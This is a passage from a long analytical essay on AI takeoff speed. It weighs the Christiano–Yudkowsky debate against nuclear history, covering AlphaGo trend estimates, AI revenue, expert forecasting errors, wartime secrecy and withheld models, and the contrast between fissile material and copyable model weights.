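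Christiano accepted the distinction and thought it supported his view. He said that innovations rarely have big effects at first, and that by the time they do, they have grown into industries. He saw deep learning as a stereotypical industry already. Its early prototypes, above all AlexNet, had changed people's views very quickly. By 2021, a typical new idea helped about as much as a modest increase in model size, and investors were putting in tens of billions of dollars because they could see roughly where the field was going.

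Yudkowsky objects that large advances often come from outside the areas where people spend most. The Wright Flyer received a tiny share of the money that went into transport, and he says the first nuclear pile and the first atomic bomb likewise received a tiny share of military research spending. That is true of the pile but doubtful for the bomb. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organised American wartime work on radar and much else, spent about half a billion dollars, less than a third of what the Manhattan Project cost. Spending on the bomb was small compared with spending on the whole munitions industry, but much larger than spending on most other research programmes.

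This dispute rests on a disagreement about how well people invest. Yudkowsky says Christiano's forecast requires a world without "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's term for truths that somebody could know but few people do. If no such secrets surround AGI, nobody can spend $1 billion on the key approach before somebody else has spent $100 million. Yudkowsky thinks investors miss things constantly. During the chat, shares connected with Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property developer, were falling sharply, and he had read about the company's troubles several weeks earlier. He asked why investors in AI should react early if heavily traded markets react that late.

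Christiano noted that the market had fallen 1.5 percent since Friday, after falling 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks, and left readers to draw their own conclusions. One week of share prices is weak evidence. His argument can hold even if many investors are foolish, because it requires only a few of them to fund each profitable step. He said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

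### AlphaGo as a test

AlphaGo is the best test of the distinction, because Yudkowsky and Christiano both had strong views about it and Go has numerical ratings. Yudkowsky saw it as an innovation that broke a trend. Many companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's chips was trying to build that system. Christiano tried to estimate how far ahead of the trend it was.

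Christiano first measured progress in stones, the handicap a stronger player gives a weaker one. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and faster hardware explained one of those stones, so it was hardly ahead of the trend. But AlphaGo was a prototype. Its self-taught successor, which he calls AlphaZero, gained roughly eight more stones. After allowing for hardware, he estimated that it was about five years ahead of the trend.

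Yudkowsky distrusted the unit. Somebody could have looked back at the record, he said, and picked whatever scale made it seem predictable. He wanted the calculation done in Elo, the standard rating of players' strength. Christiano explained that his stones were already a conversion from Elo, at about 230 points each, but he redid the sum:

3,200 points above the 2012 programs ÷ 200 points a year = 16 years of progress

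About five years had passed, so the successor was 11 years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for extra hardware and a little more because programs that play against themselves tend to get inflated ratings. That left seven to nine years. In a later note he settled on about ten and conceded that this was "a lot bigger than 5".

The estimate doubled under questioning, which favours Yudkowsky's side. Ten years is just enough to count as a discontinuity in AI Impacts' survey, so AlphaGo and its successor may well be a real discontinuity in AI. Christiano explains the jump by saying that hardly anyone had spent money on Go before. He would expect a jump of several years when a field moves from individual programmers to a large company's laboratory, but not another once spending in the field reaches billions.

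This explanation is plausible. If it is right, AlphaGo is evidence that jumps happen where few people have been trying, a rule both men could accept. They would still disagree about whether many people are trying to find whatever makes intelligence general.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, warns that a trend can depend on someone finding new methods. The search methods behind earlier Go programs had stopped improving, and even in 2021 programs that used those methods alone still couldn't approach human champions. The trend continued only because DeepMind found a new method. In Gwern's account, progress from each method follows an S-shaped curve and eventually flattens, but overall progress continues as long as somebody keeps finding the next method. Astral Codex Ten answers that such progress is still gradual. That seems right about the past, but it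 gives little reason to rely on a trend that needs a method nobody has invented yet.

It is less clear how surprised people were by AlphaGo than either side's account suggests. Yudkowsky remembered skilled forecasters giving it a 20 percent chance against Lee Sedol, but forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, put its chance at 65 percent the day before the first game. The larger surprise had come in January 2016, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion.

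### What generality changes

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions. AI seems to be another, but the bomb isn't, even though the US government spent years in the 1960s and 1970s trying to use nuclear explosions to dig craters and release natural gas.

AI has no single scale for measuring a jump. Explosives do one thing, so energy per kilogram describes them well, but an AI developer can be ten years ahead of the trend in Go and on trend in translation. Averaging over many skills produces a smoother line, but it may hide a jump in the skill that matters most, such as AI research.

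Each use of AI also takes time to develop and adopt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting them. Electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly forty years after the first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. In August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They think the delays will also slow progress in AI's abilities, since developers of products such as driverless cars have to learn from their use on real roads.

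Yudkowsky agrees that adoption is slow but draws the opposite conclusion. He says a car that handles 99 percent of road situations is worth almost nothing in existing cities, and regulators decide when anyone may sell a new vaccine. According to Astral Codex Ten, he has seriously suggested that the world could end before ordinary people can buy driverless cars. In his view, these obstacles hold back weak AI but wouldn't stop an AI powerful enough to ignore regulators.

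Slow adoption therefore doesn't support Christiano's view, although readers might take *AI as Normal Technology* as evidence for it. If nobody can deploy the weaker versions, they can't transform the economy, and governments lose the warning that a slow takeoff is supposed to give. In the extreme case, economic statistics would show no effect until the last moment. Christiano and Cotra replied in 2021 that much of the economy, including chip design, software, logistics and manufacturing, deals with few regulators and few consumers. Cotra mentioned that Google was already using machine learning to distribute work among its own chips.

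The more fundamental objection is that generality itself could arrive suddenly, through Yudkowsky's core of generality or what *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* calls a "single key insight". In an online discussion, a critic of Christiano's suggested that language models might become as important as the internet and then level off, because they are good at combining what people already know and bad at working out things that nobody knows. The critic thought that a new kind of system that could keep working things out without going astray might then pass human ability within a couple of years. If that is right, the products sold before then are no evidence about the jump.

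AI could still become general suddenly, but this has become harder to believe as language models have taken on more kinds of work. Each added skill shows either that the skill doesn't require general intelligence or that these systems are already partly general. Christiano would say they are partly general. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that the systems of the time had a "weirdly shallow" generality, which leaves room for a deeper kind. His case would be stronger if he could say which tasks the shallow kind will never manage.

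The contrast between the bomb and AI also depends on comparing one device with a whole technology. Nuclear fission has many uses. The reactor at Oak Ridge began supplying radioactive isotopes for medicine and research in 1946, the Soviet Union connected a reactor to an electricity grid in 1954, and nuclear plants now produce about 9 percent of the world's electricity. AI's generality looks less unusual when AI is compared with fission as a whole than when it is compared with the bomb.

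The most destructive use of fission came first, nine years before a reactor supplied a power grid, because a government at war was willing to pay for a weapon without waiting for a profitable product. AI companies, by contrast, have sold products from the start. A government could still finance a secret AI project as the United States financed the bomb, but private firms would already have built and sold weaker versions.

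### Sales and spending since 2021

In 2021, Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's newly released model for writing computer code, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. That would have come to at most $160 million by 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, had reached a revenue rate of $1 billion a year six months after its public release. Christiano was right that crude coding assistants would come first and find buyers, but the market grew much less steadily than he expected. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years, so the result hardly tests his view.

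The AI industry has grown in the way Christiano described. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion by July 2026. Forecasters with strong track records had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

Christiano once proposed a way to use AI revenue as evidence about takeoff speed. On the gradualist view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. People who expect a fast takeoff expect less revenue before then but rarely say how much less, so he gave equal probability to each of the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. Once revenue passes $1 billion, a third of that range is ruled out, and the odds of a slow takeoff rise by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, two thirds is ruled out, and the odds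 are three times what they were at the start. Someone who began with a one in three chance of a fast takeoff would then put it at one in seven.

The answer depends heavily on that even spread, which is Christiano's own assumption. The critic who expects language models to level off objected that you can't predict sales of ordinary AI from a belief in fast takeoff, just as you can't predict the half-life of tritium from the conservation of energy. The critic also thought it had always been obvious that AI would reach $1 billion in revenue, since translation alone is a $60 billion industry. If the range starts at $1 billion instead, the odds against a fast takeoff only double, and its chance falls from one in three to one in five. Christiano replied to the first objection that anyone who says AI will transform the world suddenly is also saying that earlier AI won't already have transformed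 it, which seems right. The revenue figures favour him, but only by a modest factor.

One of Christiano's predictions failed badly. He estimated that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, was charging about ten times what its chips cost, and he expected competitors to erode that margin and Nvidia to lose ground to other companies exposed to AI. In October 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Yudkowsky had remarked that such a durable lead didn't fit Christiano's picture of competition. The outcome supports Yudkowsky on the narrow but relevant point that one firm can stay well ahead in a rich industry that many others are trying to enter.

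### Trends in ability, and the Olympiad bet

The broadest measures of ability have risen without a large break. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR (2025), a group that tests AI models, estimated how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. This time rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for the best model of early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would reach a little over seven hours at the end of 2026. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has matched or somewhat exceeded the trend.

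The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, but it did not jump. Both measures favour Christiano's view, though nobody knows which point on either line would correspond to a takeoff.

The evidence from mathematics is more mixed. A few months after their debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed to bet on whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky above 16, according to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market page. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano said that losing might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to 50. Their forecasts imply a similar increase,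 because an event that is twice as likely under one view as under the other should double the odds in favor of the first view, which would raise 30 percent to 46.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six IMO problems, enough for a gold medal. A commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought OpenAI's result didn't yet meet the exact terms of the bet but was close to a win for Yudkowsky.

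The medals don't clearly show a jump in capability. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), also describes step-by-step progress, from problems that take top humans about a tenth of a minute to ones that take one minute, then ten, then a hundred. The medals came earlier than Christiano expected, so they count mainly against his belief that progress would take a long time. He was roughly right that it would be smooth.

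Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, but models have since reached 94 percent, in September of that year. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof came sixteen months after the Olympiad medals. To anyone who judges AI by what it can do, this looks like the sudden change that Yudkowsky said could accompany smooth scores. But the proof came from one of the industry's biggest spenders rather than an obscure project, and that company had been selling weaker versions of Claude for more than three years.

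In computer security, a rapid gain in AI's ability to find flaws has outpaced the human work of fixing them. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports more than 100,000 newly recorded software vulnerabilities by mid-November, an increase that the security firm VulnCheck attributes mostly to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of them, much the same share as before. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) cites a count of 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, with another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. The surge in discoveries supports Yudkowsky's view, while the backlog is the kind of delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

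AI has hardly affected world output so far, which still grows by about 3 percent a year. Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend until AI far beyond human ability arrives. Christiano predicts that it will first double over a four-year period, which would require growth of about 19 percent a year. If such AI arrives while growth is still in single figures, Christiano will have been wrong about how much warning weaker versions give, even if they sold well.

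## Experts who dismissed nuclear energy, and work done in secret

Yudkowsky uses nuclear history to argue that expert opinion is an unreliable source of warning, because leading physicists doubted that anyone could get useful energy from the atom until a few years before Fermi's team did it. This argument is about forecasting, so it doesn't depend on AI having a critical mass or any other similarity to uranium.

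### Moonshine and ten percent

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine", according to the next day's *Times*, as quoted by Today in Science History. He already doubted in 1923 that people could control the atom well enough to make it do their work, according to a newspaper report from that year, *The Power of the Atom*. He was also correcting exaggerated claims. After John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium atoms in his laboratory in 1932 by firing protons at them, a British newspaper announced that this might multiply the world's electrical power by 160, as quoted in New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*.

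The newspaper's figure probably compared the energy from one successful collision with the energy of the proton that caused it. But at 250,000 volts only about one proton in a billion produced a fragment, so the apparatus used tens of millions of times more energy than it released. Rutherford was right about this method. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a short cabled report in the Ashburton Guardian, left the method out, as most retellings have since. He did think the atom held a lot of energy, and according to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

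Rutherford missed a different method, which used neutrons. These have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them as they repel protons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed. By his later account, he was crossing a street in Bloomsbury when he realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction.

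The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells this story in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about the risks of AI. He says the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in under a day, and concludes that we shouldn't bet against human ingenuity. "Essentially solved" is too generous, because Szilard had no element that would sustain a chain reaction and spent five years failing to find one. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that there was no longer any need to maintain the patent. That week Hahn and Strassmann were writing up the discovery of fission, and they hadn't been looking for a source of energy. Szilard's letter is arguably better evidence than Rutherford's speech that such discoveries are hard to foresee, because Szilard had the right idea and badly wanted to find a chain reaction.

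Fermi's doubts came after the discovery of fission. Early in 1939, Szilard wanted him to treat a chain reaction in uranium as a serious danger. Szilard recalled that Fermi called it a remote possibility and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, reports this as 90 percent confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The arithmetic is the same, but this wording makes Fermi sound more dismissive than he was. One in ten is a high probability for something nobody had observed, and events with that probability do sometimes happen. He also changed his mind quickly. Within about two months, experiments by his group and by Szilard had found that uranium gives off extra neutrons when it splits. Yudkowsky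 believes Fermi said a year later that fission power was fifty years away, if it was possible at all, but says he didn't keep the citation.

### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky's essay takes its title from a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reported the smoke 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does, so they can leave without embarrassment. He argues that there will be no such alarm for AGI, because people will be able to explain away every sign short of AGI itself.

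The nuclear stories support one step of that argument. Experts who say a technology is fifty years away, he suggests, usually mean that they can't see how to build it. That feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. They also judge by how hard the work is with today's tools. In Yudkowsky's comparison, Rutherford's generation split atoms a few at a time and couldn't imagine doing it any other way. (He has Rutherford dismissing energy from fission, which nobody discovered until a year after Rutherford's death.)

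Another step in the argument is that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. Fermi's ten percent estimate doesn't illustrate this well, because in early 1939 he was as well informed as anyone. He and Szilard had the same facts but drew different conclusions. The point applies much better to the years after 1940, when the best work was secret.

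At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, one panellist named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another said that programs wouldn't reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense determines what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky takes the silence as a sign that the panellists had no model behind their confident talk of distant AGI. The Winograd forecast narrowly came true. Programs still scored about 70 percent in early 2019 and reached 90 percent that summer.

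Some readers were not persuaded. One, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, granted that a secret laboratory might be far ahead but answered that seeing no sign of one is still some evidence that none exists. Another argued that a forecast can stay the same until the event happens and still be sound. Somebody who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the last one. Similarly, a forecaster who says "twenty years" every year might be reasoning correctly about a discovery that could come at any time. The mistake would be to assume that an average wait of twenty years means the discovery can't come sooner.

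### How much doubt is worth

The inference from these stories is that expert doubt shortly before a breakthrough is only weak evidence against it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after hearing the doubt = odds before × (chance of doubt if a breakthrough is near ÷ chance of doubt if it isn't)

Suppose experts express doubt in 80 percent of cases when a breakthrough is near and in 95 percent when it isn't. Somebody who thought there was a 10 percent chance that a breakthrough was near should lower that to about 8.6 percent after hearing experts express doubt. Their doubt is therefore weak evidence against the breakthrough. Yudkowsky agrees that an expert's forecast of "fifty years" is not a sign that something will happen in two.

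Rutherford and Fermi are relevant only to the first of those chances, since people retell their stories because the doubters were wrong. Few people remember the doubters who were right. In July 2023, for example, a team in South Korea claimed to have made a material that conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. Many specialists doubted the claim, and within a few weeks other laboratories had shown that it was wrong.

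Experts have also expected technologies too soon. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 Cockcroft, who had split lithium under Rutherford, said he was 90 percent certain that a British machine called ZETA had achieved fusion. British scientists withdrew the claim that spring. In December 2022 an American laboratory became the first to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much electricity as the reaction released.

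Fusion is a counterexample to the popular lesson that technology arrives sooner than experts think, but it doesn't make expert doubt more reliable. If experts are often hopeful about technologies that are decades away, they doubt such technologies less often, which lowers the second probability in the formula. Their doubt is then even weaker evidence about when a technology will arrive, and their optimism is weaker evidence too.

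Some predictions about AI have been too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five more recent predictions whose deadlines have passed, and counts four as misses. The misses include predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that an AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five cases are very few, and the site records the "loudest" public predictions, so it is selective in the opposite direction from the stories about Rutherford.

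### 1933 or 1939?

When Rutherford gave his speech in 1933, nobody knew of a reaction that could release the energy. By the time Fermi gave his ten percent estimate, fission had been discovered. News of it reached America in January 1939, and within weeks many physicists saw that a bomb might be possible. The physicist Philip Morrison recalled that about a week after the news arrived, there was a very bad drawing of a bomb on Robert Oppenheimer's blackboard. By March, teams in Paris and New York had detected the extra neutrons that fission releases.

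Experts continued to disagree, but about quantities. Niels Bohr worked out that slow neutrons split mainly the rare uranium-235, and thought that separating enough of it for a bomb would mean turning the whole country into a factory. His description of what a bomb would require was fairly accurate, but he took it as a reason to expect no bomb.

Expert opinion on AI today looks much more like expert opinion on nuclear energy in 1939 than like Rutherford's dismissal of it as "moonshine" in 1933. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the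 cost of human labour. If AGI comes this century, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it comes before 2039. The median forecast among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, was 2047.

The experts' dates may still be too late. The same survey asked for predictions of the longest tasks AI would complete by the end of 2026, as measured by METR, at an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3.1 hours.

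Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that most had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18. The worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, found by AI. Todd's own forecast had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

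Todd's explanation of these errors is less dramatic than Yudkowsky's. Progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters weren't sure whether it would stay fast, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also read test scores on the wrong scale. A rise from 2 percent to 4 can take the same amount of progress as a rise from 10 to 20, so anyone who adds two points a year to a low score will forecast far too little improvement. In both cases the forecasters underrated a trend they could see, rather than missing an idea like Szilard's.

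Most of them also correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. But eighteen months is a short test, and a single burst of progress in that time could make nearly everyone look too cautious. If AGI depends on an undiscovered core of generality, AI researchers are in the position of nuclear physicists in 1933, and we can infer little from the success of current methods about when anyone will find it. The evidence that they are closer to the physicists of 1939 is that existing methods keep working on tasks that experts thought were decades away.

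### Szilard's campaign for silence

Within days of hearing about fission, Szilard began asking physicists to keep their results secret. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warning that a chain reaction could lead to extremely dangerous bombs. Fermi thought secrecy was contrary to the spirit of science but agreed to delay his papers if others would. Joliot refused. In April his team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, well above what a chain reaction needs, though the estimate was too high. By the end of the month, two scientists in Hamburg had written to the German war ministry about nuclear explosives.

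American journals went on printing important results for another year. In June 1940 *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, and British physicists protested. That year Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, organised a voluntary system in which editors sent sensitive papers to a committee before publishing them. By then Szilard had persuaded Fermi to hold back a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons. German physicists measured impure graphite, concluded that it wouldn't work and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this hindered them.

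In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing and that the leading physicists in the field were no longer publishing. He took this as a sign of secret work and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project.

The bomb was sudden for some people and not for others. Most of the world learned of it from Harry Truman's announcement on 6 August 1945. Truman himself had received his first full briefing in April, almost two weeks after becoming president. Most of the workers at Oak Ridge hadn't known what their factories were for. People at Los Alamos had worked on the weapon for more than two years and had seen it tested three weeks before the announcement. They could be unsure whether the Trinity test would work, and awed when it did, without being astonished that anyone had built a bomb.

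The best evidence for Yudkowsky's point about average knowledge comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists and secretly recorded their conversations. Werner Heisenberg, who had led much of Germany's uranium research, at first refused to believe the news that a uranium bomb had been dropped on Hiroshima. About a week later he gave the others a lecture that explained fairly well how such a bomb could work. He was among the ablest physicists in the world, but he had mainly been missing the results other people had produced over the previous five years.

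### Models held back

AI companies now withhold their strongest systems for a time. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who say that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Employees disagree about whether to release these models or reserve them for internal use. The companies are withholding the models mainly because they have struggled to make them safe, whereas Szilard wanted to keep knowledge from an enemy.

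METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes secrecy with a motive closer to Szilard's. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, then redacted from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other AI developers. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

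*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. The difference is small, but readers of the public version couldn't tell how close to two the estimate was.

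METR's conclusion surprised professional AI forecasters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the boldest of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. They now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, whereas the most bullish of them had previously given even odds of one before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because of information from inside one company. However, METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold.

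A simple calculation shows how far secrecy can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a company publishes nothing for T years and works throughout at s times its earlier pace. It makes s × T years of progress at the old rate, while an outsider who extends the old trend expects T. When it finally releases a model, the model is ahead of the trend by

(s − 1) × T years

At double the old pace, one year of silence produces a one-year surprise, so a ten-year surprise, AI Impacts' minimum for a discontinuity, takes ten years of silence. If the pace hasn't changed, s is 1 and the new model falls exactly on the old trend, however long the company waited. It will still startle anyone who assumed that the last public model was the best in existence, because for them the jump is the full s × T.

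Secrecy did not create the bomb's jump in explosive power. By the same formula, the jump equaled 6,800 years of progress at the earlier rate, and physicists had stopped publishing only about five years before Hiroshima. Secrecy hid the preparations, such as the pile and the enrichment plants, from people who might have understood them, but the jump from TNT to Fat Man was just as large for those at Los Alamos.

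AI companies hide much less than the Manhattan Project did. They sell weaker models to the public, their employees talk to reporters, and they announce what their unreleased models have done. Mills notes that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an unreleased research version of Claude, so the public learned of that model's ability before anyone outside the company could use it. If companies stopped releasing frontier models, outsiders would lose most of this information and T would start to grow.

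Insiders can be surprised too. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic have "shocked researchers", but does not say whether those researchers had worked on the models. Scientists at Los Alamos knew roughly what they were building but were unsure whether it would work, whereas AI developers can be fairly sure that a larger training run will produce a better model without knowing what it will be able to do until people test it.

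## Scarce fissile material against chips and copied software

Building an atomic bomb takes fissile material as well as knowledge. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet device was close to a copy of it. The Soviet Union still needed four years to test that device, largely because it first had to find uranium and produce plutonium. Critics of the nuclear analogy often start by pointing out that a bomb needs material that is rare, slow to produce and hard to hide, whereas an AI system is software that anyone with the file can copy.

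These critics are mostly arguing about whether governments can control AI, but their objection also matters for how suddenly AI could advance. A shortage of an essential input can delay the first success, limit how fast the first developer can build on it, or slow imitators. AI might resemble the bomb in one of these respects but not the others.

### Two materials and nine states

Nuclear weapons are fairly easy to restrict because their fissile material is hard to obtain. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist who wrote a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), notes that only two isotopes are suitable for a weapon's core. Plutonium-239 has to be manufactured, and uranium-235 makes up only a tiny part of natural uranium. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that supplied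 them, and one of the Oak Ridge buildings was about half a mile long. Even with these plants running, the American stockpile held only nine bombs in 1946.

According to Panda, Manhattan Project scientists understood before the Trinity test that the bomb had no essential secret they could keep to stop it from spreading. Governments later concentrated on the fissile material instead. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for it in countries without nuclear weapons, and they know from physics roughly how much is cause for concern. PRCP (2024), a peace research centre in Prague, gives the "significant quantities" as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

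Nuclear weapons spread slowly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, followed by Britain in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but experts count it as a nuclear state, which brings the total to nine, including the United States. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an article in the journal Risk Analysis, credits the low total to a robust nonproliferation regime.

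Scarcity alone doesn't explain how few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Several countries that could have built a bomb, including Japan and West Germany, decided not to, and South Africa built six and dismantled them. Scarce material gave inspectors something to count under the treaties, but alliances and politics also did much to limit the number of nuclear powers. An equally scarce input to AI would therefore not guarantee that only a few countries had advanced AI.

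### Methods, weights and the ability to train

The claim that AI is easy to copy combines three things that spread at very different speeds: the methods for building a model, the weights of a finished one, and the ability to train a model as good as the best.

New AI methods spread within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other companies produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. The release of o1 had shown them, among other things, that such a model could be built. Hiroshima likewise showed other governments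 that an atomic bomb could be built, but they still had to obtain the fissile material.

Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need a new training run, which might take three months, while the rival kept improving. In practice, copying the method takes longer because the company also has to find out which details matter.

A model's weights can spread in hours. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion weights. If each takes one byte to store, the file is 3 terabytes, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in under seven hours. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) contrast the spread of weights with that of nuclear technology, since other countries can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges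 crossing borders.

Theft also works differently, because stealing plutonium leaves a gap in the owner's accounts, while a thief can copy weights and leave the original file in place. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, support the comparison between chips and uranium but concede that releasing weights has no obvious nuclear parallel.

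A company can copy a model file as often as it likes, but it needs enough chips to run the model for many people. Moonshot unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run short of computing power. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations run K3 on their own machines.

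The ability to train a leading model spreads most slowly. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments rather than on the final training of the models they release. Someone who downloads a model gets the result of those experiments but not the means to run the next ones. They can adapt the model and share it, but they may have to wait for someone else to produce a much better one.

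### Months behind instead of years

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep them private. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is a rough measure of how long only a few developers control a new ability.

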